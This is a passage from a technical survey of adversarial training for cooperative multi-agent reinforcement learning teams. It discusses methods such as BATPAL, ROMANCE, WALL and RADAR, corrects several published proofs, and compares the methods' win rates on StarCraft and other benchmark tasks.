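An agent cannot do this calculation in a real battle because it does not have the policies of its teammates or the attacker. BATPAL approximates it with a small recurrent network of 128 units, which takes the agent's own history and outputs the probability of each type. During training, the algorithm has the true type and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that type. The penalty is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The agent's policy network receives these probabilities along with the history, so the agent can act differently towards a teammate that is probably slightly faulty and one that is probably hostile.

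The belief network comes from EIR-MAPPO, the method in Li and colleagues' work on Byzantine failures. Kazari and Dán describe EIR-MAPPO as the special case of BATPAL with one level, where each team member is either healthy or controlled by a worst-case attacker. The attacker learns on a faster timescale than the team, so the team always trains against a near-best response.

Li and colleagues compare two ways an agent can prepare for an unknown attacker. It can choose its behaviour from the probabilities it had before the episode, or it can act on beliefs it updates during the episode. They prove that the second is at least as good in the long run, because the beliefs converge to the truth if every type had some chance of occurring. The proof lets the episode length go to infinity, but a StarCraft battle may end before a unit has seen enough to identify the attacker's type. Still, in a battle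 of four Marines against three, their method, EIR-MAPPO, earned about 25% more reward on average than the comparison methods, across attacks that included random actions and distorted observations.

### A limit on regret

The regret of a team against an attacker is the best return that any team could get against it, minus the return that this team gets. Kazari and Dán prove a limit on regret for a team that has the best possible worst case within one level. If the state is visible to all, its regret against any attacker in level $k$ is at most

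$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{max} - V_{min}).$$

On 2s3z with four levels, the limits are 2.8, 5.65, 8.5 and 11.3 points. With one level, as in EIR-MAPPO, the limit is 11.3 for every attack, however mild.

No team can earn more than $V_{max}$ against any attacker. By the definition of the level, the reference team earns at least $V_{max} - \frac{k}{K}(V_{max} - V_{min})$ against every attacker in it, so the team with the best worst case in that level must earn at least this much too. Subtracting this lower bound from $V_{max}$ proves the result.

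By the same argument, the reference team, which has never trained against an attacker, already meets the limit. The result favours mild attacks because these by definition barely hurt an ordinary team. It therefore gives no evidence that training against the levels helps. It does show that a team preparing only for the worst attacks may give up the good return that an ordinary team would still get against a mild attacker.

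The limit also applies to a team prepared for one victim and one level, whereas BATPAL's single team has to cover all 21 types and work out which one it faces. On 2s3z, this seems to lower its win rate most against the mild attackers. The team won 66%, 55%, 60% and 70% of its battles against levels 1 to 4. That is 30 points below the teams that trained for one known attack at level 1 but only 3 points below at level 4, probably because an attacker that behaves almost normally is hard to recognise. In the foraging game, the gap was larger against severe attackers. BATPAL's team scored 0.17 and 0.18 below such teams at the two mild levels and 0.27 below at both severe ones.

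### Does a gap in severity guarantee different behaviour?

BATPAL has no term that rewards attackers for differing. Kazari and Dán argue that it does not need one, because attackers with very different severities must also behave differently. Their Proposition 3.2 tries to prove this for rewards between −1 and 1. It takes two attackers $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities over the states that the game visits under $\rho_1$. If the reference team earns $V_0(\rho_1)$ and $V_0(\rho_2)$ against them, the proposition states that

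$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\rho_1 \,\|\, \rho_2)\big] \geq \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}\,\big(V_0(\rho_1) - V_0(\rho_2)\big)^2.$$

This is false, as a game with one decision shows. The victim starts in a state that pays 1 per step until it leaves, and after that the game pays nothing. Let $\gamma = 0.99$. Attacker A leaves with probability 0.01 at each step and attacker B with probability 0.005. An attacker that leaves with probability $p$ produces a return of $1/(1 - \gamma(1-p))$, which is 50.25 for A and 66.89 for B. The proposition then requires a divergence of at least

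$$\frac{0.01^2}{2} \times 16.64^2 \approx 0.0138.$$

In the paying state, the true divergence is

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.005} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.995} \approx 0.0019.$$

Under A, the game spends about half of its discounted time in that state, and afterwards the two attackers can act identically. The average divergence is therefore about 0.001, a fourteenth of what the proposition requires.

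The error is in a step that uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the difference between two policies' returns as a discounted sum of advantages over the whole game. An advantage is how much better one policy's action is than the other policy's average choice. The discount weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in this example, so replacing the sum with an average requires multiplying by 100.

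Kazari and Dán leave this factor out of this proof, although they include it in their formula for the attacker's gradient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which they cite for the lemma, includes the factor, and Sun (2021) derives it step by step in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*. In the example, the average advantage of A's choices over B's is −0.166, while the returns differ by −16.64.

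The repair is simple. The rest of the proof contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because action values can be as large as that, and it uses Pinsker's inequality to turn differences in probability into a divergence. With both factors in place,

$$\big|V_0(\rho_1) - V_0(\rho_2)\big| \leq \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\rho_1 \,\|\, \rho_2)\big]},$$

and squaring gives the original inequality with $(1-\gamma)^4$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^2$. That version holds, but in the example it requires a divergence of only 0.0000014, about 700 times less than the true one.

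Proposition 3.3 inherits the problem. It gives a minimum for the average divergence among the attackers of all $K$ levels:

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2 (V_{max} - V_{min})^2 (K-2)}{12K}.$$

With the 2s3z values and four levels, this minimum is about 0.0005 as published and 0.00000005 with the correct power, even if single rewards stay within the assumed limit of 1. Both values are so small that the four attackers could be nearly identical. With two levels the minimum is exactly zero, because the two attackers can be just on either side of the boundary.

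The game with one decision also weakens the intuition behind the propositions. A victim that never leaves gets the best return, 100, and one that leaves at once gets the worst, 1. Attacker A has a severity of 0.503 (level 3) and attacker B has 0.334 (level 2), yet a teammate that watched one episode could hardly tell them apart, because small changes in behavior add up to a large loss over a long game. StarCraft attackers may well be more distinct, and Kazari and Dán point to earlier experiments in which more harmful attacks tended to look more abnormal to the healthy agents. The case for severity as a source of variety therefore rests on experiments.

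### What each part contributes

Kazari and Dán removed or replaced one part of BATPAL at a time and tested the resulting teams on 2s3z against attackers that none of the teams had faced before. The table gives win rates in percent. The last column is for the attacker that trained against the team with $q = 0.5$, where the attacker controls its victim half of the time.

| Version | No attack | Minimises the team's reward | Also tries to look normal | Attacker from $q = 0.5$ training |
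|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 98 | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| No belief | 96 | 33 | 30 | 36 |
| True type in place of the belief | 100 | 34 | 42 | 39 |
| No clipping of attacker updates | 96 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Four fixed attackers | 94 | 42 | 14 | 19 |

Each figure under attack comes from 50 battles with each of the five victims, so chance in individual battles leaves an error of about three points. The gaps are far larger. However, Kazari and Dán do not report how much the ablation results vary between training runs, and that variation can be much larger than three points.

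Without the belief, the team's win rate against the reward-minimising attacker falls from 72% to 33%. More surprisingly, the team does no better when given this attacker's true type than with no belief at all, whereas in Li and colleagues' tests the true identities helped about as much as the learned belief. Kazari and Dán explain that the type records how severe an attack is but not what the attacker does. An unfamiliar attacker may have level-3 severity and still behave more like the level-1 attacker the team trained with. A fixed label then probably leads the team to respond to the wrong attack, while a learned belief can follow the attacker's behaviour.

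The version without clipping uses plain policy-gradient updates for the attackers. Kazari and Dán think its attackers end up far outside their levels, so the team no longer faces the range of damage that the levels should provide.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the severity levels. The four fixed attackers came from a separate procedure that gives each one a different balance between doing harm and looking normal. A team trained against them had a win rate of 42% against the reward-minimising attacker but only 14% against the one that also tries to look normal, although its training population included attackers of that kind. Kazari and Dán conclude that variety is necessary but not sufficient. But the experiment changes two things at once, because the fixed attackers neither follow severity levels nor keep learning as the team improves. A cleaner test would keep the attackers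 learning and remove only the limits on their severity.

The method's components matter less in Spread, where three agents have to cover separate landmarks. On a scale where 1.00 is roughly the best clean score, the full method scored 0.81 against the reward-minimising attacker, compared with 0.70 without the belief and 0.78 with four fixed attackers. Removing the belief lowered the score more when nobody attacked, from 1.00 to 0.81. A team trained against many attackers but unable to judge whether one is present may play cautiously all the time.

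### How many levels

More levels give the team a finer range of attackers, but each added level needs another network and more training. Kazari and Dán compared three, four and five levels. These are the win rates in percent on 2s3z.

| Attack | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Minimises the team's reward | 16 | 72 | 79 |
| Also tries to look normal | 23 | 52 | 53 |
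| Tries harder to look normal | 55 | 71 | 76 |
| Attacker trained against EIR-MAPPO | 10 | 38 | 29 |

Going from three levels to four makes a large difference, but adding a fifth changes little. Because the results at four and five levels are similar, the 72% in the ablation table is less likely to have come from one lucky training run.

BATPAL with three levels did oddly badly against the reward-minimising attacker, with less than half the 35% win rate of EIR-MAPPO, which has a single level. If adding levels helped steadily, the win rate with three should have been between those with one and four. Kazari and Dán do not explain the drop, and a poor training run is a plausible cause.

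The effects were much smaller on the other tasks. On MMM, no result changed by more than six points between three levels and five. In the foraging game, the score against the reward-minimising attacker rose from 0.18 to 0.35 with the fourth level and stayed there with the fifth. Four levels are therefore a reasonable default, but training with five is a useful check, because three levels were clearly too few on one map and nearly enough on another.

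### Harm and behaviour as measures of variety

ROMANCE counts two attackers as different when they choose different victims or attack at different moments, while BATPAL counts them as different when they do different amounts of harm. For example, attacks on two neighbouring Zealots, which ROMANCE counts as very different, may have the same severity. An attacker that lures teammates out of the fight and one that stands still and lets the enemy through may also leave the reference team with the same return. BATPAL would then put both in the same level and train the team against only the attacker in that level that currently does the most harm.

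Training attackers at different levels of severity makes them differ in how much harm they do, even when the team has a single weak point. Vinitsky and colleagues, who relied on random starting weights and randomness in the gradient estimates for variety, expected their attackers to come out identical in that case. Attackers at different severity levels may still all use the same sabotage, because an attacker can reach a lower level by carrying it out less often. Kazari and Dán construct attackers of this kind, mixing the worst attacker with the victim's normal policy, to prove that every level contains an attacker. Training against such a population would teach the team to judge how often a teammate misbehaves, but not to recognise a new kind of sabotage.

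A third measure is based on how the learner has to respond. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) applies it to unfamiliar partners who share the learner's goal, and generates partners that require different best responses. By this measure, the two attackers on neighbouring Zealots would count as one if the same formation defeats both. The lure and the idle unit would count as two if the team has to stay put against the first and fill a gap against the second. This measure is closest to what adversarial training needs, since a new attacker is useful only if the team has to learn something from it. However, it takes a lot of compute, because finding a best response means training a team.

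A designer could also combine the first two measures by keeping several attackers in each severity level and rewarding them for choosing different moves. Four levels with three attackers each would need 12 attacker networks instead of four, and each network would need its own battles with the reference team.

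## Attacks on several teammates

A team that trains against attacks on one member mostly learns to help that member. On MMM, the ROMANCE team waited for a missing Marauder and shielded dying Marines until the Medivac could reach them. These plans work only if the helpers are free to act. If an attacker disturbs one Marine and, a step later, also disturbs the Medivac and the Marines shielding him, the rescue fails and the helpers have neglected their own tasks. ROMANCE's attackers can switch victims between steps, but they disturb only one unit at a time, so the other helpers can still act.

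*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2025) introduces an attack on the helpers, modelled on how wolves hunt. It also introduces WALL, a method that trains the team under this attack.

### How the Wolfpack attack works

On MMM, where the team has ten units, one Wolfpack attack lasts four steps:

1. On the first step, the attacker draws a unit at random and forces it to take the action that lowers the team's estimated value $Q_{tot}$ the most. With QMIX, this is the action the unit itself values least, so the rule is the same as ROMANCE's.
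2. The attacker selects the four teammates whose action preferences would shift the most in response.
3. On each of the next three steps, it forces all four to take their most harmful actions. The first victim acts normally again, but without their support.

The attacker finds the likely helpers by computing one imaginary learning step. It measures how much the first attack cost the team and adjusts each teammate's values in the direction that would reduce this cost:

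$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \hat{\mathbf{a}}), \qquad \tilde Q_j = Q_j - \beta\, \frac{\partial \Delta Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_j}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action the team chose, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the one it carried out, and $\beta$ is a learning rate. The attacker applies the softmax function to each teammate's old and new values and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting distributions. It next attacks the teammates with the largest divergences.

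In one battle on MMM, the first attack made a unit stop shooting and walk towards the enemy. The method then picked four teammates to attack: two that were shooting at the first victim's attackers, one that would have moved in front of the victim, and the Medivac. The enemy killed the first victim. When the researchers picked the four nearest teammates instead, the Medivac and the guarding unit remained free and protected it.

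However, the formula doesn't work with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that computes $Q_{tot}$ by adding up the units' values. The drop in $Q_{tot}$ from the first attack then depends only on the first victim's values, so the gradient is zero for every teammate and the formula cannot rank them. WALL still did about as well with VDN as with QMIX. Either the program departs from the formula, or the exact choice of helpers matters less than the MMM example suggests.

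### Choosing the moment

A transformer trained on recorded battles predicts the next states and observations. From these predictions, the attacker estimates $\hat\Delta_l$, the total loss in $Q_{tot}$ from a four-step attack starting at step $l$, for the current step and each of the next 19. The probability of attacking now, at step $t$, is

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\hat\Delta_t / T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(\hat\Delta_l / T)},$$

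where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the attacker favours the worst moments. If all 20 starting points look equally harmful, the probability is 5%. Suppose that attacking now would cost the team one point of value more than attacking at any of the other 19 steps. The probability is then 28% with $T = 0.5$, the researchers' default, but 99.9% with $T = 0.1$ and 5.5% with $T = 10$.

Teams trained with a very low temperature were less robust because they faced attacks only at a few predictable moments. Teams trained with a very high temperature also did worse because the attacks often missed important moments.

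### What the budget counts

If the attacker makes $K_{WP}$ attacks in an episode and each has $t_{WP}$ follow-up steps, the total budget is

$$K = K_{WP} \times (t_{WP} + 1).$$

Two attacks with three follow-up steps each give $K = 2 \times (3 + 1) = 8$.

This budget counts steps with an attack, while ROMANCE's similar-looking budget on 2s3z and MMM counts changed actions. On MMM, each Wolfpack attack changes one action on the first step and four on each of the next three, for a total of 13. With $K = 8$, Wolfpack can change up to 26 actions, compared with eight for a ROMANCE attacker.

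The next table shows teams' win rates, in percent, under Wolfpack attacks on four maps. The last four columns show teams trained with plain QMIX, random attacks, ROMANCE and WALL. Each method started from a QMIX team already trained for one million steps and continued training for three million more.

| Map | $K$ | Actions changed (at most) | Plain QMIX | Random attacks | ROMANCE | WALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
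| 2s3z | 8 | 14 | 39.8 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 92.2 |
| 8m (eight Marines a side) | 4 | 10 | 11.4 | 40.4 | 28.6 | 83.6 |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 26 | 59.2 | 68.4 | 81.2 | 98.8 |
| MMM | 8 | 26 | 10.4 | 63.6 | 48.8 | 95.0 |

ROMANCE's protection carries over only partly to attacks on several teammates. On MMM, its team wins almost five times as often as the plain team but still loses half its battles. Training against simple random attacks produced a better team than ROMANCE on 8m and MMM, although results varied widely between training runs.

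The larger number of changed actions probably explains part of the damage. Two other maps allow a fairer comparison. Their teams have only three units and the Wolfpack attack has a single follow-up victim, so it changes one action per step, like ROMANCE's attackers. On 3m, plain QMIX won 31% of games under Wolfpack attacks and 67% under ROMANCE's evolved attackers. With three Stalkers against three Zealots, it won 84% and 72%, so the Wolfpack attack was no stronger there.

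On 8m and MMM, the researchers also tested versions of the attack that chose the nearest teammates or random moments, with the same length and number of victims. These versions were weaker, and teams trained against them were less robust. This is better evidence that coordination matters than the comparison with ROMANCE's attackers.

### WALL under other attacks

A team trained against the Wolfpack attack should do well against it, so attacks WALL did not train on are a harder test. The researchers tried random attacks and attackers from separate runs of ROMANCE's evolutionary search. The table gives average win percentages over six maps. The ERNIE method discourages policies from changing sharply when their observations change slightly.

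| Training method | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL beat ROMANCE by an average of six points against the attackers that ROMANCE trains on. In repeat tests with VDN and with QPLEX, another value-based algorithm, its lead over the best alternative was between four and six points. The lead varied by map. On 3m, WALL and ROMANCE were about level when using QMIX (87% and 86%), and ROMANCE was slightly ahead when using VDN.

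The training budgets make it hard to say why WALL won. WALL trained with $K = 12$ on 2s3z, which allows up to 21 changed actions per episode, and with $K = 16$ on MMM, which allows up to 52. ROMANCE trained with its published settings, under which its attackers change at most eight actions on either map. Yuan and colleagues found no detectable gain from raising ROMANCE's training budget from 8 to 10 on 2s3z, but a much larger increase might help. Training ROMANCE on 2s3z with 21 changes per episode would show whether WALL's advantage comes from the pattern of its attacks or from their number.

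### One designed attack instead of a population

The researchers designed WALL's attack pattern, and the current team's value estimates determine the details. The attack adapts without a separate round of training because the team's worst actions and likely helpers change as the team does. WALL has no population, archive or attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

Choosing the first victim at random adds some variety to the attacks. The researchers found that this produced more robust teams than always starting with the unit whose disruption would harm the team most. Always starting with that unit may make the attack slightly stronger on MMM, but the team sees fewer situations. This fits the argument for training against populations, since variety helped the team more than a slightly stronger attacker did.

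The drawback is that every attack follows the same script. A team trained with WALL never meets an attacker that lures its teammates away over many steps, or one that controls a unit for a whole battle. The researchers also did not test the finished WALL team against a newly trained attacker, which could have looked for weaknesses outside the script. Kazari and Dán did not test WALL under permanent control, so it is unknown whether it avoids the collapse they saw with ROMANCE.

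The script also needs tuning. The researchers searched over the number of attacks, their length, the number of follow-up victims and the temperature. On 8m, the team learned worse with four follow-up victims than with three, and four-step follow-ups were too severe on both 8m and MMM. The planning transformers also add computation. WALL is the best-supported of these methods for a designer who expects brief, coordinated disruption. If the attacker's behaviour is less predictable, a single script is a weak substitute for varied attackers, but the Wolfpack attack could be one member of a larger population.

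### Training with a varying number of attackers

Wolfpack victims recover after a few steps. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) had already studied teams in which several members work against the others for a whole episode.

Earlier methods fixed the number of attackers. M3DDPG, for example, trains each agent as if all its teammates were hostile. In many tasks an agent can't achieve anything alone, so it learns nothing from this training. Making a smaller fixed share of teammates hostile avoids this, but the designer has to know in advance how many agents will fail.

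Phan and colleagues' method, RADAR, gives every agent two policies, one for cooperating and one for attacking, and trains them in phases:

1. It draws the share of attackers at random between 0 and 1.
2. It plays ten episodes and picks that share of the agents at random each time. These agents use their attacking policies, and the rest cooperate.
3. It updates the cooperating policies in odd-numbered phases and the attacking policies in even-numbered ones.

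Because the team size changes, RADAR cannot use a mixing network with a fixed number of inputs, such as QMIX's. It instead sums the agents' values as VDN does, which works for any number of agents, and keeps a separate sum for each side.

RADAR rounds the number of attackers up, so a team of four trains with one, two, three or four attackers equally often and practically never with none. Phan and colleagues found that when half of the team consisted of unfamiliar cooperative agents, RADAR did slightly worse than ordinary cooperative methods in three of the four settings they tested. The rounding may have contributed to this.

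Phan and colleagues tested each method in a hunting game with four or eight predators and a simulated factory in which four or 16 agents move between machines. They compared the methods by their worst results across tests with unfamiliar partners and with a quarter, half or three quarters of the agents attacking. RADAR's worst result was better than the other methods' in three of the four settings and about level with ordinary methods' in the four-predator game. However, the attackers in these tests were produced by RADAR's own algorithm with the share of attackers fixed, which may have favoured RADAR.

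A comparison with fixed shares of attackers supports varying their number. In the small factory, training without attackers worked better on average than training with half the agents attacking, but the reverse was true in the large one. With a single cooperating agent, performance improved fastest at first and then fell as the attackers learned to block that agent. RADAR ranked first or second in every factory test without any tuning of the share.

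### Two or three captured units

Kazari and Dán extended BATPAL, their method of training against attackers of different severity, to several victims. They treat the captured units as one compound agent whose action combines their individual actions, and measure severity for the whole group. In principle, training for three victims also covers attacks on two, because an attack on two units is like a milder attack on three.

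They trained teams this way on MMM with three victims and tested them with two and three victims. The table gives win rates in percent. The one-victim results come from their main experiments, in which teams trained with one victim. In the generalised max-min method, the attacker controls its victim only half the time during training.

| Attack | Victims | BATPAL | Generalised max-min | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
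| Mildest severity level | 1 | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| | 2 | 64 | 68 | 40 |
| | 3 | 28 | 18 | 14 |
| Also tries to look normal | 1 | 82 | 70 | 78 |
| | 2 | 44 | 16 | 27 |
| | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimises the team's reward | 1 | 89 | 79 | 78 |
| | 2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BATPAL is ahead in most rows, but its win rate against the reward-minimising attacker falls from 89% to 32% when the attacker captures a second unit, and to zero with a third. WALL's win rate on the same map was 95% under attacks that disturbed up to four units at once but lasted only eight steps in total. How long the attacker keeps control therefore seems to matter more than how many units it reaches.

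Kazari and Dán conclude that, with three victims, an attack as severe as the reward-minimising one makes the task too hard for any of the methods. For single victims, they trained a team against only that attack, with advance knowledge of it. They did not do this for three victims, so it is unclear whether seven healthy units could still win.

### The growth in victim sets

Part of the difficulty is that an attacker could capture many different groups of agents. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ victims from $N$ agents, so a team of ten has 10 possible single victims, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If the number of victims is also unknown, there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possible groups.

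On MMM, BATPAL with four severity levels has 41 types for a single victim, counting "no attack" as one. With three victims, it would have $4 \times 120 + 1 = 481$. If all types remained equally likely, each, including "no attack", would appear in training about a twelfth as often. The belief network would also have to distinguish 481 types within the same short battle.

Trying every group is impossible for large teams, since there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 agents from 1,000. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that finding the most harmful group is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

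Their method estimates how much damage a group of agents could do from recordings of normal cooperation, without training an attacker for each group, and then adds victims one at a time. Choosing 100 agents from 1,000 this way takes about 95,000 comparisons. In 17 of 18 tasks, it found groups that did more damage than those found by competing methods. A greedy version can miss agents that do damage only in combination. The method does not train teams, but it could help a defender decide which groups to include in training.

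Another option is to train without attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces MIR3, which penalises the mutual information between what agents have seen and what they do. Agents then react less to their teammates' behaviour, so a captured teammate has less influence over them. When two of five Marines were captured in a battle against three, MIR3 held up better than several methods that train with attackers. It added about 17% to QMIX's training time.

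The penalty needs careful tuning, because setting it too high ruined both cooperation and robustness. According to the paper, MIR3 may also do worse than training against explicit attackers when only a few kinds of failure are possible. It therefore suits large teams, which have too many possible groups of victims to train against, better than teams whose designer can name the one or two units likely to fail.

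## Alternating the two trainings and avoiding cycles

Whatever method produces the attackers, their training must be coordinated with the team's. Each side trains against a frozen copy of the other, so an update to one side makes what the other has learned slightly out of date. Over many rounds, the team can learn to withstand a growing range of attacks, or it can keep relearning the same two defences.

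### One generation after another

After setting up an archive of attackers, ROMANCE repeats these steps for 800 generations:

1. Draw a population of attackers from the archive according to their scores (four by default).
2. Freeze the team. Each attacker plays a batch of battles against it, and the algorithm updates all four attackers. Repeat this $N_{adv}$ times.
3. Freeze the attackers. The team plays a batch of battles against each of them, and QMIX updates the team. Repeat this $N_{ego}$ times.
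4. Offer the four updated attackers to the archive, which admits the ones that differ enough from those it already holds.

Yuan and colleagues built their versions of RARL and RAP from the same loop, but without steps 1 and 4.

Every battle in this loop includes an attacker, but the team still sees plenty of normal play because the attackers mostly wait. Methods that give the attacker permanent control have to supply normal play separately, as BATPAL does with its "no attack" type.

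### A frozen attacker as part of the game

Step 3 relies on QMIX working unchanged while an attacker interferes. Yuan and colleagues' second theorem justifies this for a deterministic attacker, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, by moving the attacker into the rules of the game. Suppose that in a certain state, with three attacks left, the attacker always makes the second Zealot retreat. For the team, ordering that Zealot to attack in that state then has the effect of a retreat, as if the map had a trap there. The new game has these parts:

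- The state is $(s, k)$, as in the attacker's own task, and the units still cannot observe $k$.
- If the team chooses $\mathbf a$ and the attacker turns it into $\hat{\mathbf a}$, the reward is $R(s, \hat{\mathbf a}, s')$.
- The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \hat{\mathbf a})$, and $k$ falls by one if $\hat{\mathbf a} \neq \mathbf a$.

Every team policy earns the same return in this game as it does under attack, so the same policy is best in both cases. The proof compares the Bellman equations of the two games, first with no attacks left and then with more. The formula in the theorem mistakenly gives the full probability to both possible values of the next $k$, so the probabilities add up to 2, but the proof uses the correct version.

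However, ROMANCE's attackers pick their victims at random, so the second theorem does not apply to them. The third theorem applies to random attackers but gives a weaker guarantee. Under this theorem, there is a game in which every team policy has a value no higher than its value under attack. A team that does well in that game would therefore do at least as well under attack.

The proof depends on what Yuan and colleagues call a basic property of expectation, namely that

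$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,g(X)] \geq \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\;\mathbb{E}[g(X)].$$

A fair coin is a counterexample. Let $X$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with $f = X$ and $g = 1 - X$. One of the two is always 0, so the left side is 0, while the right side is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The inequality holds when $f$ and $g$ tend to be large together, but the game does not guarantee this.

Both the proof and the bound fail. Suppose the attacker forces one of two moves, each with probability ½. The first leads to state A with probability 0.9 and earns 0, or to state B with probability 0.1 and earns 10. The second is the same with A and B swapped. The team's expected reward is 1. Yuan and colleagues' construction averages the reward for each next state over the attacker's moves, ignoring how likely each move is to lead to that state, which gives 5 for both A and B. The constructed game is therefore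 worth 5, but the theorem requires it to be worth at most 1.

The remedy is to weight each reward by the probability that the attacker forces the move and that the move leads to $s'$:

$$\tilde P(s', k' \mid s, k, \mathbf a) = \sum_{\hat{\mathbf a}} \pi_{adv}(\hat{\mathbf a} \mid s, \mathbf a, k)\, P(s' \mid s, \hat{\mathbf a}),$$

$$\tilde R(s, k, \mathbf a, s', k') = \frac{\sum_{\hat{\mathbf a}} \pi_{adv}(\hat{\mathbf a} \mid s, \mathbf a, k)\, P(s' \mid s, \hat{\mathbf a})\, R(s, \hat{\mathbf a}, s')}{\tilde P(s', k' \mid s, k, \mathbf a)}.$$

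Both sums run over the joint actions $\hat{\mathbf a}$ that leave the attacker with $k'$ attacks. In the example, the battle reaches A with probability 0.5. Of this, 0.45 comes from the first move, which gives no reward, and 0.05 from the second, which gives a reward of 10, so the average reward in A is $0.05 \times 10 / 0.5 = 1$. The average reward in B is also 1, and the game has the correct value of 1.

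Multiplying $\tilde P$ by $\tilde R$ gives exactly the expected reward in the Bellman equation of the attacked game. Every team policy therefore has the same value in both games, so the lower bound becomes an equality. The correction does not change the algorithm, because QMIX learns from the rewards of actual battles, which already occur with the right probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues note that the result extends easily to a population of attackers. If the algorithm draws one attacker $j$ for a whole battle, the state must be $(s, k, j)$, because what happens next depends on which attacker is present. These results hold only while the attackers stay frozen, so they don't guarantee that 800 generations will make progress.

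### How alternation goes in circles

In an invented example, an attacker can strike either the healer or the front line. Two team members are free to respond, and each must choose which target to guard before the attack. The table gives the team's chance of winning in percent.

| Defence | Attack on the healer | Attack on the front line |
|---|---|---|
| Both guard the healer | 80 | 30 |
| Both guard the front line | 30 | 80 |
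| One guards each | 10 | 10 |

Suppose both guards protect the healer. The attacker's best response is to strike the front line, which cuts the team's win rate to 30%. The team's best response is to move both guards to the front line, which restores the win rate to 80%. The attacker then switches to the healer, the guards move back, and the cycle repeats. Each side keeps improving against its current opponent without getting stronger overall.

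Any fixed defence guarantees at most 30%. The team can do a little better if each member tosses its own coin. Both then guard the right target a quarter of the time, both guard the wrong one a quarter of the time, and they split up the other half:

$$0.25 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 10 = 32.5.$$

No other choice of separate probabilities guarantees more. If the two members can see the same coin flip, they never split up, and the guarantee rises to $(80 + 30)/2 = 55\%$. No defence can guarantee more than that, because an attacker that picks its target at random limits every defence to 55% or less.

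Randomness alone therefore adds 2.5 points to the guarantee here, and sharing it adds another 22.5. The team would not need to communicate during the battle, because the designer could give every unit the same random number beforehand. This works only if the attacker cannot read the number. An attacker that has captured a unit probably can, and the guarantee then falls back to 30%.

A QMIX team always takes the action it values most, so it cannot exceed 30% in this example. MAPPO units choose at random but independently, which limits them to 32.5%. A real battle is easier than the example because the units can see where the attacker strikes and move, so the example applies best when they have to commit before seeing this.

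The cycle also requires both guards to switch together. If they learn separately, training can get stuck instead. When both guard the healer and the attacker strikes the front line, a guard switching alone lowers the win rate from 30% to 10%, so neither has a reason to switch. QMIX is prone to this because it cannot represent cases where one guard's best choice depends on the other's. Training would then look stable while the team stayed at its worst-case result.

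### Keeping old attackers

While the attacker in the example strikes the front line, the team loses its ability to defend the healer. An archive guards against this forgetting by bringing back old attackers, so the team has to remain able to handle them.

Even with both attackers in the population, a deterministic team in the example would settle on one fixed guard. It would win 55% on average against the two, but only 30% against the one its guard doesn't cover. An archive therefore helps most when the units can recognise an attack as it unfolds and choose between responses they have kept practising.

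No experiment removes ROMANCE's archive, so the evidence for it is indirect. Yuan and colleagues' results for single alternation do look unstable. On 3s_vs_3z, teams trained with RARL won 80.6% of battles without an attacker, with a 95% confidence interval of ±27.5 points over five runs. Plain QMIX won 98.3% and ROMANCE 97.8%, both with intervals within ±2 points. The wide interval suggests that at least one RARL run went badly wrong. But unstable results are only weak evidence of cycling, because training with random attacks, where no attacker learns and so nothing can cycle, also had an interval of ±17 points on 2s3z under strong attacks.

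A league uses different kinds of opponents for different purposes. The classic example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its main agents as training against exploiters, which target their weaknesses, and against past versions, which prevent forgetting. Step 2 of the loop, which trains the attackers against the current team, fills the role of the exploiters, and ROMANCE's archive fills the role of the past versions.

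### Solving the game between stored policies

An archive returns old attackers to training but does not work out how often the team should face each one, or whether the team itself should vary its play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) compute both. The method keeps a set of policies for each side and repeats the following steps:

1. Play every stored attacker against every stored defender and record the average results in a table.
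2. Solve the table as a small zero-sum game, which gives each stored policy a probability.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the sets, and stop when neither does better than the policies already there.

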